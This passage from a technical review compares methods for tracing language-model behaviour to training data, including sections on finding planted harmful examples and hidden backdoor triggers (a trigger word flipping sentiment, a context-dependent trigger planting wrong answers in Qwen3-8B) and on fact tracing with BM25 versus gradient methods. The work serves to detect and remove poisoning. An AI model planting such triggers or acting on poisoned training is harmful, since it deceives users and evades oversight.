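| ToxicChat | 32% | 41% | 23% | 27% |
| XSTest-response | 62% | 86% | 72% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench | 56% | 60% | 55% | 59% |

On JailbreakBench, the model gave the worst kind of reply to more than half of the prompts even without the planted examples. The answer key lists the planted data as the cause of the model's unsafe replies, but the model would probably have given most of them anyway.

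The last two columns show the result of removing each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and retraining. Jiao and colleagues did this with four methods, three models and three datasets, and LESS gave the lowest share of very harmful replies in all nine combinations of model and dataset. WildGuard found more of the planted examples, but LESS may be better at picking out the examples that matter most.

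The individual figures are noisy, however. Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.98 on JailbreakBench with Llama-3.1-8B, so its top 30 must have been almost all planted examples. Yet removing those 30 raised the share of very harmful replies from 60 to 74 per cent.

### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a feature of the input, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, that changes how a model behaves. An experimenter plants one by adding the feature to some training examples and pairing them with the wrong answer. These poisoned examples can otherwise look ordinary, and the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

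Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested whether EK-FAC and TRAK could find poisoned training images when given a single misclassified test image. They poisoned 500 (1 per cent) of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 in one of three ways. Each method flagged the images that scored above a threshold.

| How they altered the images | Found by EK-FAC | EK-FAC precision | Found by TRAK | TRAK precision |
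|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image, wrong label | 100% | 2.9% | 71% | 1.4% |
| Patch in the corner, wrong label | 67% | 2.8% | 94% | 1.9% |
| Faint pattern, label unchanged | 17% | 0.8% | 50% | 1.0% |

Neither method consistently missed the poisoned images, but both had very low precision. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images to find all 500 that had the faint pattern and wrong labels. When the labels were unchanged, poisoned images were no more common among the images either method flagged than in the whole training set.

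As a remedy, *Δ-Influence* proposes comparing each training image's score before and after changing the test image and its label. Scores for poisoned images should fall consistently, because the change breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong answer. The method raised precision to between 3 and 18 per cent on CIFAR-10.

The new method found only 19 per cent of the poisoned images with unchanged labels, but removing everything it had flagged and retraining ended the attack. When the researchers removed the other 81 per cent of the poisoned images instead, the attack still succeeded every time. Scoring a method against all 500 planted images therefore penalises it for missing many that the attack didn't need. The comparison isn't quite clean, because precision was only 3.3 per cent. The flagged set included roughly 2,800 unpoisoned images, and some of these may also have supported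 the attack.

A later result on language models, from a method called RepT, looks much better. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a training set of ordinary instructions in which 5 per cent of the examples began with a trigger word and had a response with altered sentiment. Gradient-based methods, including LESS, had an AUPRC between 0.04 and 0.11 on three models, where a random ranking would score about 0.05. RepT, the researchers' own method, scored 1.00 on all three. It compares both the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient that shows how the activations at the start of the response should change.

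The paper explains the poor results of gradient methods by saying that short responses have larger gradients than long ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because LESS uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size. RepT's perfect score is also hard to interpret. Every poisoned example contained the trigger word, and the other examples were ordinary instructions, so a search for that word would have done just as well.

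### A trigger that works only in some contexts

In 2026, Li and colleagues, whose team included three of the same researchers, built a test that a search for the trigger alone can't solve. They again used Qwen3-8B and 5,000 ScienceQA examples. Every question carried one of two context markers, and the trigger led to a wrong answer in only one context, called the active context here. The training set had 500 poisoned examples with the trigger in the active context, 500 with the trigger in the inactive context and the right answer, and 4,000 with no trigger. The wording of the trigger and context markers also varied. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 81 per cent of questions with the trigger in the active context and was still about 94 per cent accurate on the controls.

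Li and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained. These are averages over three training runs:

| Ranking | AUPRC | Poisoned examples removed | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 11% | 81% |
| Gradient size | 0.12 | 9% | 81% |
| Representation similarity | 0.49 | 49% | 57% |
| TRAK, raw score for the answer | 0.19 | 20% | 81% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.48 | 50% | 56% |
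| TracIn, answer margin | 0.78 | 75% | 5% |
| TracIn, raw score for the answer | 0.87 | 84% | 5% |
| Answer key (all 500 removed) | – | 100% | 5% |

The loss on the whole response does worse because it averages over every token, and most of the response is an explanation that the poisoning did not change. Only the final answer is wrong, so a measure based on the answer gives a much clearer signal.

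Removing three quarters of the poisoned examples ended the attack as completely as removing all of them, and removing a fifth had no effect. TracIn's higher AUPRC with the raw score than with the margin therefore made no practical difference. Where a ranking led to the removal of about half of the poisoned examples, the outcome varied widely between runs. Li and colleagues did not remove a random three quarters for comparison, so TracIn may have picked the most effective examples, or any three quarters may have been enough.

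Representation similarity found many of the poisoned examples, but it also ranked many distractors highly. These examples with a harmless trigger made up 21 per cent of its top 500, twice the share expected by chance, compared with only 0.1 per cent of the top 500 for TracIn with the raw score.

Li and colleagues also kept the triggered questions the same but used the methods to trace the right answer instead of the planted one. TracIn's AUPRC for the poisoned examples fell from 0.87 to 0.06, below the random level, as expected if those examples make the right answer less likely. The AUPRC for representation similarity stayed at 0.49 because that method compares prompts and ignores the answer. This is good evidence that TracIn's scores depended on the behaviour as well as the wording of the question.

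The result for TracIn replicated on Gemma-2-9B, with an AUPRC of 0.86, but not on Llama-3.1-8B, where TracIn scored 0.46 and representation similarity scored 0.63. Llama had also learned the trigger less well, giving the planted answer only 49 per cent of the time.

Even in this test, a method might find the poisoned examples by searching the training data, without attribution. The test questions share both the trigger and the active context with the poisoned examples, so a word search might rank those examples highly, but Li and colleagues did not include one. The explanation in each poisoned example also still supports the right answer, so a program could find the poison without the trained model by looking for answers that contradict their explanations. Removing the examples it found would also end the attack. The retraining result therefore confirms that the answer key is right, but it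 can't show whether a method found the examples by attribution or by reading the data carefully.

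## Tracing facts: when word matching beats attribution

Text search competes especially well with attribution when the behaviour is a statement of fact. In fact tracing, the task is to find the training documents from which a language model learned a fact it outputs, such as that Carleton College is in the USA. BM25, a search engine formula, often finds documents that state the fact more reliably than any attribution method, even though it doesn't use the model. Either the benchmarks reward the wrong thing, or the attribution methods miss evidence that is plainly in the training data.

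### The FTRACE benchmark

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FTRACE-TREx, a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts each one contains. Each of the about 1.56 million training examples blanks out one of the two things that a fact connects, and the model is trained to fill the gap. The queries are short template sentences about the same facts. The answer key for a query lists the training sentences whose annotations include its fact.

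The model, mT5, had already trained on Wikipedia, so Akyürek and colleagues tested only queries that it failed before this fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards.

Scoring every sentence with gradients would have taken too much compute, so the methods ranked a short list for each query. Each list contained the labelled sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. BM25's score is the same as it would be on the full data, because its top 100 are on the list. The other methods' scores are best cases, because the lists contain far fewer wrong sentences than the full data.

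A second version, FTRACE-Synth, has 50,000 facts about invented entities. Each entity has four names, such as "entity-3300" and "entity-MMMCCC", and each relation has several wordings, so a query shares fewer words with its supporting examples. The table gives each method's best result.

| Method | Real facts: mean reciprocal rank | Real facts: Recall@10 | Invented facts: mean reciprocal rank | Invented facts: precision at 10 |
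|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Representation similarity | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.995 |

On real facts, BM25 led clearly by reciprocal rank but only slightly by recall. Adding the scores of the other two methods gave a recall of 0.62. The order of the methods reversed on invented facts.

BM25 does well on real facts because names are rare. In a common version of the formula, a word that appears in n of N documents has the weight ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). Among 20 million sentences, a name that appears in three has a weight of about 15.6, while a word that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. Sentences that contain the name therefore rank at the top, and a sentence that states a fact about Carleton College nearly always contains "Carleton".

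TracIn did better with checkpoints from before fine-tuning (0.62) than with checkpoints from during it (0.49). Akyürek and colleagues suggest this is because the fine-tuned model has already learned the facts, a cause much like the low-loss penalty described earlier. A method can therefore do fairly well on FTRACE without using the fine-tuned model at all.

### Stating a fact and moving a prediction

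*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) distinguishes documents that state a fact from documents that make the model more likely to give the answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens, and tested for both kinds of document with queries about 5,415 facts.

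To test whether a method finds documents that state the fact, they used mean reciprocal rank and the share of facts with at least one such document in the top ten. They used the tail-patch score to test whether it finds documents that move the prediction. Their version is the change in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a single retrieved document, averaged over the top ten.

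The paper's method, TrackStar, is a refined form of gradient similarity. It divides each part of the gradient by its typical size during training, compresses the result, and gives less weight to directions that all the queries share, since these reflect the question template more than the fact. It then takes the cosine between the query's processed gradient and that of each training example.

Chang and colleagues first ranked 19.6 million annotated Wikipedia sentences. They then ranked all 365 million passages of C4 and used another language model to judge which passages supported each fact. In the table, Gecko is a model that represents texts as vectors so that a search can compare their meanings.

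| Data searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in the top ten | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| Wikipedia sentences | Answer key | – | – | 0.52 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
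| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding text that moved the prediction. Even the sentences in the answer key raised the probability less than TrackStar's choices did, so a method that reproduced the key perfectly would have had a lower tail-patch score than TrackStar.

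Many of TrackStar's top passages suggest the answer without stating it. When the model said that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the highest-ranked passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the highest-ranked passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Of all the passages in TrackStar's top tens, 62 per cent contained at least part of the answer's name, which may simply make the model more likely to give that answer. TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact as models became larger and trained for longer, so the passages that state a fact and those that influence the model's answer may overlap more in better models.

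The tail-patch score is biased towards gradient methods. One small training step on a document lowers the query's loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, and gradient similarity calculates that dot product. But gradient methods can still score poorly. On C4, a plain dot product raised the probability by only 0.04 points because it picked long, irrelevant passages.

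The tail-patch score is also weak evidence of which documents originally taught the model a fact. A document that taught the fact early in training may have almost no effect when the model trains on it again, because the model already predicts it well. Conversely, a page that repeats the word "English" dozens of times would probably raise the probability of "English" as the answer to any question about languages, including one about a particular newspaper, and the score would count that as a success.

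Chang and colleagues also found that short candidate lists had made earlier results look far too good. Their version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it ranked about 300 wrong sentences per query, as in earlier work, but 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million sentences.

### Replacing the answers to break word overlap

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE favours BM25 because the supporting sentences look so much like the queries. For their own fact task, they took 20 pairs of entities, such as Microsoft and Google, and replaced one with the other in half of the training examples where it was the answer. In one example, they changed the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, to Canada. They also added 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training examples.

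The models sometimes extended these replacements to new subjects. Asked where the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died, for instance, a model answered Canada. Jiao and colleagues used only held-out questions to which the model gave the planted wrong answer all five times. The task was to find the training examples with the same replacement.

This removes most of the word overlap, but it also changes the task. No training document says that Ferrero died in Canada, so the method has to trace a general error to many examples about other subjects. The wrong answer is still a shared word, which probably explains why BM25 usually placed a responsible example near the top.

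The last column of the next table comes from a retraining check in the paper's appendix. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest for each entity, retrained the model, and asked it the same questions again. Before the removal, the model gave the planted answer every time.

| Method | Pythia-1B: Recall@50 | Pythia-1B: mean reciprocal rank | Llama-3.1-8B: Recall@50 | Llama-3.1-8B: mean reciprocal rank | Llama-3.1-8B: planted answers after retraining |
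|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.771 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.790 | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.466 | 0.768 | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |

Each pair has about 60 replaced examples on average, so even a perfect ranking would have a Recall@50 of only about 0.8. BM25 now finds far fewer of the responsible examples than the best gradient methods do. But on the 8B model, representation similarity nearly ties with the cosine method, at 0.625 against 0.626. Breaking the word overlap defeated BM25 but not representation similarity, which compares activations and, like BM25, makes no causal estimate.

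The same two methods differ greatly when the model is retrained without the examples each one chose. The model still gave the planted answer 20 per cent of the time without the examples chosen by representation similarity, but only 1 per cent without those chosen by the cosine method. If this result replicates, scoring against the answer key hid a large difference in which examples mattered.

The evidence for it is thin. The cosine method also did better on Llama-3.2-1B (10 per cent against 28), but the two methods were almost level on Pythia-1B (13 per cent each). The averages cover five rounds of questions to a retrained model, so they don't capture the variation between training runs.

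Jiao and colleagues also don't report results from removing random examples. They selected questions that the original model got wrong every time, so some of the wrong answers would probably have disappeared in any new training run. That may be why even the dot product, which found few of the responsible examples on the 8B model, appeared to remove two thirds of the planted answers.

### Invented articles and their anti-documents

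*DataDignity*, from Microsoft, instead uses documents that keep the shared topic but remove the answer. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of the 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles mentioned earlier, with five short questions about each. Every article has paraphrases and versions that put the facts needed to answer the questions into a different setting. These all count as correct sources. Each article also has anti-documents, which keep its subject, name and style but delete or change those facts. A method that ranks documents by topic alone would rank an anti-document as highly as a correct source.

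The researchers further trained nine language models on this material and collected their answers to the questions. They also disguised the questions in four ways. The next table shows the percentage of answers with at least one true source in the top ten, averaged over the models.

| Question | Best of 11 retrieval baselines | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
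| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison between the model's activations on a document and the words of the model's answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained on answers with known sources, with anti-documents as examples to reject. Someone tracing an ordinary model would have no such answers to train it on.

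FakeWiki shows how much a search can depend on the wording of a question, but it doesn't settle the dispute over BM25 because the study tests neither BM25 nor any gradient method. Its only word-matching baseline, MinHash, found almost nothing. MinHash estimates the proportion of short word sequences that two texts share, which is tiny when one is a question and the other an article. BM25 doesn't have this weakness, and it might have matched the invented names in the questions to the right articles, or to their anti-documents.

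The best method, ScoringModel, may not be tracing the models' training either. On unchanged questions, it scored between 76 and 79 for all nine models, and it worked best when given only the text of the question, answer and document. Such a ranking could work just as well for a model that had never trained on the articles. *DataDignity* cautions that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim, and it includes no retraining.

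### Faulty labels or weak methods

If the labels in FTRACE are the problem, removing the documents an attribution method selects should damage the model's knowledge more than removing the labelled documents does. Park and colleagues tested this with TRAK, which had matched FTRACE's labels less well than BM25 had. When they removed documents and retrained the model, accuracy on the facts fell further without the documents TRAK selected than without the labelled ones. They concluded that the benchmark was probably at fault.

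Jiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. They used 285 FTRACE facts with ten supporting examples each, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained.

| Model | BM25: Recall@50 | LESS: Recall@50 | Facts still correct without BM25's choices | Facts still correct without LESS's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.174 | 49% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 36% | 30% |
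| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.036 | 39% | 29% |

On the 8B model, LESS found hardly any of the labelled examples, yet removing the documents it selected did more damage than removing those BM25 selected. How well a method finds the labelled examples is therefore a poor guide to the effect of deleting the documents it selects.

This still doesn't show that LESS found where the model learned each fact. The models' main training data probably included many of these facts, so deleting the sentences that state them would not remove the facts from the models. LESS may have picked examples that taught the model how to fill in a blank, in which case removing those examples would have lowered the model's accuracy on every fact. Jiao and colleagues don't report accuracy on unrelated facts after the removal, which would show whether this happened.

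Yu and colleagues interpret BM25's success on their own benchmark of invented facts as a failure of the gradient methods. The models could not have known those facts beforehand, and the evidence was plainly in the text, but most gradient methods failed to identify it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, looked for such failures with real facts. They trained a small model from scratch on Wikipedia, so no earlier training could interfere. For facts the model had learned, they then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common. They trained a second model on the remaining text.

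The first model answered about 660 of the 3,221 fact questions correctly, and the second model got 261 of these wrong. It still got about 400 right, even though nearly every sentence that could have stated those facts had been removed from its training data. Some of these correct answers may be guesses, since the test was multiple choice. The second model also got about 160 questions right that the first got wrong, so some of the 261 losses may also be due to chance.

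Sindlinger and colleagues then tested three influence methods on the 261 lost facts. Even with the best method, only 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer. With K-FAC, a slightly simpler form of EK-FAC, 19 per cent mentioned both and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some of the sentences that mentioned only one may have been real causes, because the researchers had removed many such sentences before training the second model. Others look like errors. About a fifth of K-FAC's top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers think this happens because the cosine gives a single name too much weight in a very short text.

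BM25 did worse than the best influence method in the main comparison, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Each sentence was scored for the right answer, minus its score for a wrong one. For BM25, this subtraction cancels out the words of the question and leaves only the name of the answer. BM25 did much better when sentences were ranked in the ordinary way.

Better influence estimates agree more with BM25, which also suggests that the methods are partly at fault. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts. On OLMo2-1B, BM25 shared 1 per cent of its top 100 with gradient similarity and 11 per cent with EK-FAC, the better estimate, against 0.1 per cent expected by chance. If the methods disagreed with BM25 only because the documents that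 state a fact can differ from those that cause the answer, a better estimate of the cause would have no obvious reason to agree more with BM25. But EK-FAC and BM25 still differed on 89 per cent of their top 100, and retraining would be needed to tell which list was right.

The evidence therefore supports both explanations. FTRACE's labels don't identify the documents whose removal does the most damage, so BM25's higher score there doesn't show that it is better at attribution. But the gradient methods also fail on invented facts, where faulty labels are a much less likely cause. An experiment could separate the two causes by starting with facts that a model loses when the documents stating them are removed. The experimenter would remove equal numbers of documents chosen by BM25, by the attribution method and at random, retrain several times, and test both the chosen facts and others of the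 same type. If removing the attribution method's choices made the model lose the chosen facts but keep the others, the labels would explain the method's low score. If removing BM25's choices did this better, the method would have missed evidence that simple word matching can find.

Word matching is already the practical choice for someone who only wants to read a source for a model's claim. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a public tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its full training data, trillions of tokens long, in real time. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one prompt with EK-FAC. They suggest using BM25 to make a shortlist and an influence method to reorder it. This saves much computation, but the shortlist would leave out documents like the Amsterdam recording, which shares only the word "orchestra"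 with the question about Munich.

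## Invented facts with one property of the data changed at a time

BM25 beats gradient methods at tracing facts on some existing benchmarks but not on others. These benchmarks differ in training data, questions and task, so comparing them can't explain why the results conflict. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to change one property of the training data at a time. Every fact in it is invented, so the model could have learned it only from documents written for the experiment.

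### Two kinds of invented fact

The function task adds new words to the model's vocabulary as names for functions (here f1, f2 and so on) and their answers (v1, v2 and so on). Function f7 returns v7 for any number. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the training documents. Each is 109 to 170 words long and in one of seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or an annotated set of software tests. A typical test question is "The output of f7(67) is". The documents never use this wording or any input from 1 to 100, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence from them.

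The routing task teaches rules for sending everyday objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Each object has four yes-or-no properties, but only one determines the queue. In one rule, luggage with a red strap goes to Birch and all other luggage goes to Cedar, whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Every document about a rule states it in words and shows the same eight worked cases. The questions use different nouns, such as "valise" instead of "suitcase", and combinations of properties that don't appear in the documents.

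Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact (N, from 1 to 50) and the number of facts (25, 50 or 100). In the function task, they could also add one distractor for each document. A distractor for f7 might be "The output of g7(31) is v7", which shares the question's wording and contains the right answer but is about a different function. For each version of the data, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, three times, with the documents in a different order each time.

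With 50 functions, the models were 89 per cent accurate after training on one document per function and 100 per cent accurate with five or more. With distractors, accuracy was between 78 and 99 per cent. The rules were harder to learn, and accuracy on them rose from 69 per cent with three documents per rule to 96 per cent with 50.

### More documents and distractors

This table shows Recall@N for the version with 50 functions. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

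| Documents per function | TRAK | EK-FAC | Gradient similarity (dot product) | BM25 | TRAK, distractors | EK-FAC, distractors | BM25, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
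| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

BM25 does well because only the documents about f7 contain the word "f7". Distractors share only the rest of the question's wording. BM25 also scored perfectly on the routing task, where each rule has its own property words. No gradient method scored above 0.32 there.

The number of facts usually mattered less. EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per function, its recall fell from 0.67 for 50 functions to 0.22 for 100.

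Some of the trend may come from differences in how often the documents were repeated. Without distractors, every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it trained on each document 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50. TRAK's fall also depends on how much it compresses the gradients. The table uses the standard 4,000 numbers per gradient. With 126,976, TRAK's recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51, and it beat EK-FAC at every N, but it still scored almost zero once there were distractors.

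### How averaging and confidence hide the evidence

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients of its tokens, so for most of these methods its score is the average of its tokens' scores. The function documents have about 250 tokens each, and only a few of them give the function's value. The others mostly add noise, an effect that Yu and colleagues call dilution. (A token's score is only a rough guide to the effect of deleting it, because the activations at each position also carry information from earlier tokens.)

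The training loss makes dilution worse by giving little weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. Let p be the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is −ln p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)), which compares the correct token with all the others combined. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to p are

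- cross-entropy: −1/p
- negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

The derivative for cross-entropy is therefore 1 − p times the other one. Both losses depend on the model's weights only through p, so by the chain rule the same ratio holds for the gradients:

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth as long at p = 0.99 and half as long at p = 0.5. So if two tokens have log-odds gradients of equal length, the one with p = 0.5 counts 50 times as much under cross-entropy as the one with p = 0.99. A fine-tuned model has learned the fact, so it may well be confident about the tokens that state it.

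This is the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described, applied to single tokens. The cosine version of gradient similarity can't correct it, because it rescales the whole document's gradient and leaves the tokens' relative contributions unchanged. The cosine version had an average recall of only 0.08 on the function task without distractors.

An invented example shows how much the loss can matter. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, six of which state the answer. Those six each have a log-odds score of 5 and p = 0.99. The other 234 each have a score of +1 or −1 at random and p = 0.5.

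| | Total from the six answer tokens | Typical size of the noise from the rest | Average of the ten highest tokens | Same average in an irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative log-odds | 30 | 15 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

With cross-entropy, the noise is 25 times as large as the evidence, and the ten highest-scoring tokens are all irrelevant. Switching to negative log-odds makes the evidence twice as large as the noise and puts all six tokens that state the answer among the ten highest-scoring.

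### From a recall of 0.01 to 1.00

Yu and colleagues made two repairs based on this diagnosis. They computed the documents' gradients from the negative log-odds, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. These are the results for gradient similarity in one of the hardest settings, with 50 functions, 50 documents for each and an equal number of distractors:

| | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
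|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Average of the top ten tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across all values of N, neither repair was enough by itself when there were distractors. Average recall was 0.05 with the negative log-odds loss alone, 0.14 with the top ten tokens alone, and 0.99 with both. Without distractors, the negative log-odds loss alone raised average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, so token selection could add almost nothing.

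Document length explains much of this difference. A distractor has only about 12 tokens, and one of them is the answer. If that token scores 5 and the rest cancel out, the distractor's average is 5/12, or 0.42. The 240-token document in the earlier example has six such tokens but averages only 30/240, or 0.125, so it ranks below the distractor. Adding the scores instead of averaging them gives 5 for the distractor and 30 for the document. When Yu and colleagues added up the log-odds scores of all the tokens, gradient similarity had an average recall of 0.85 with distractors. Much of the apparent dilution in this setting therefore comes from dividing by length.

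The routing task shows more clearly which tokens matter. In one document, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of items and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. Negative log-odds gave the highest scores to the words that matched the answer and ranked it 12th. But even with both repairs, the best gradient method on this task, EK-FAC, had an average recall of 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25. TrackStar remained poor on functions with distractors, at 0.13. It rescales documents in its own way, which may favour short ones.

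### The repairs on real facts

Yu and colleagues tested whether the repairs work outside their own benchmark by applying them to FTRACE, the benchmark of Wikipedia sentences from the previous section. They chose 50 facts that a small model, mT5, had learned during fine-tuning. For each ranking, they removed 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples, the number that FTRACE labels as stating those facts. They retrained the model eight times for each gradient ranking, and three times each for BM25 and the labelled examples. The table gives the fall in accuracy on the 50 facts, in percentage points.

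| Ranking | Original score | Negative log-odds | Negative log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient similarity | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | – |
| FTRACE's labelled examples | 9 | – | – |

Negative log-odds helped all three gradient methods. Token selection mattered much less, and it sometimes worsened the result by up to six points when Yu and colleagues removed fewer examples. One likely reason is that each FTRACE example is a single sentence, which contains less irrelevant text than a CATT document. FTRACE sentences also don't compete with distractors a twentieth of their length.

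TRAK's rise from 8 to 40 may exaggerate the value of the repair. In Park and colleagues' own removal test on FTRACE, accuracy fell by 34 per cent for TRAK, 10 per cent for BM25 and 12 per cent for the labelled examples. They used TRAK as designed, averaging over several models, while Yu and colleagues used one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Park and colleagues measured the fall from the original model, which had answered every chosen question correctly. Yu and colleagues measured it from models retrained on the full data, which answered 86 per cent correctly on average.

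In the earlier removal experiments, a method might have lowered accuracy by selecting sentences that teach the model how to answer a whole type of question. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on thousands of other facts of the same types. Removing the examples chosen by the repaired TRAK lowered this accuracy by 12 points, and removing BM25's choices lowered it by 2. Accuracy on the chosen facts had fallen by 40 points for TRAK and 15 for BM25, so about 28 and 13 of those points, respectively, were specific to those facts. This makes it more likely that gradient methods can find real causes that BM25 misses, although BM25's list contained 76 per cent of the labelled examples and TRAK's only 24 per cent.

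So a weakness that Yu and colleagues found with invented facts also affected real ones, and correcting it helped in both cases. But results on CATT did not reliably predict which repaired method would do best on FTRACE. On CATT's functions without distractors, repaired gradient similarity had an average recall of 1.00 and TRAK only 0.37. On FTRACE, removing the examples TRAK chose did nearly twice as much damage as removing those chosen by gradient similarity. Pearson and colleagues found similar reversals between artificial and real bugs. This comparison is looser than theirs because the two tests use different models and measures.

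FTRACE is also similar to CATT. Both test whether a method can trace short factual answers that a model learned in fine-tuning, so success on both is little evidence that the method can trace behaviours such as a tone or a habit. A user with no answer key has no obvious way to choose how many tokens to count, and the routing task needed more than the function task did.

### When fifty documents teach one fact

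Under CATT, a method should give a high score to all 50 documents that teach a fact, even though removing any one of them would change very little. If each document independently gives the model a 50 per cent chance of learning the fact, the probability that the model learns it from m documents is 1 − 0.5^m.

| Documents that teach the fact | Effect of removing one | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing all |
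|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

With 50 documents, the effect of removing one would be less than a trillionth. A method that estimated this effect perfectly would score all 50 near zero, so any unrelated document with a tiny effect on the answer could rank above them. CATT would count this as a failure, although every score was correct.

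Redundancy may therefore explain part of the decline in TRAK and EK-FAC as N rises, but not why gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 when only one document taught each function. Removing that document would have removed the fact, so it should have received a high score.

Two teams disagree about the factor 1 − p, possibly because their tests measure different things. TRAK starts from the log-odds and then multiplies each example's score by 1 − p to match the training loss. When Park and colleagues left this factor out, TRAK's linear datamodeling score on a two-class image task fell from 0.50 to 0.39. Yu and colleagues found that leaving it out helped on FTRACE. The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about models trained on random subsets of the data, which usually still contain other examples that teach the same thing. An example that the model already predicts well therefore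 often has little effect, and the factor correctly lowers its score. But if the aim is to find every document that taught a fact, the factor gives low scores to the ones the model learned best. The tests also differ in data and model, which could explain the disagreement instead.

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to average over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to account for duplicates. If a subset leaves out one of two copies, the other matters more. This helps less when 50 documents state the same fact, because a random half of the data would still contain about 25 of them.

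### Removing the whole group

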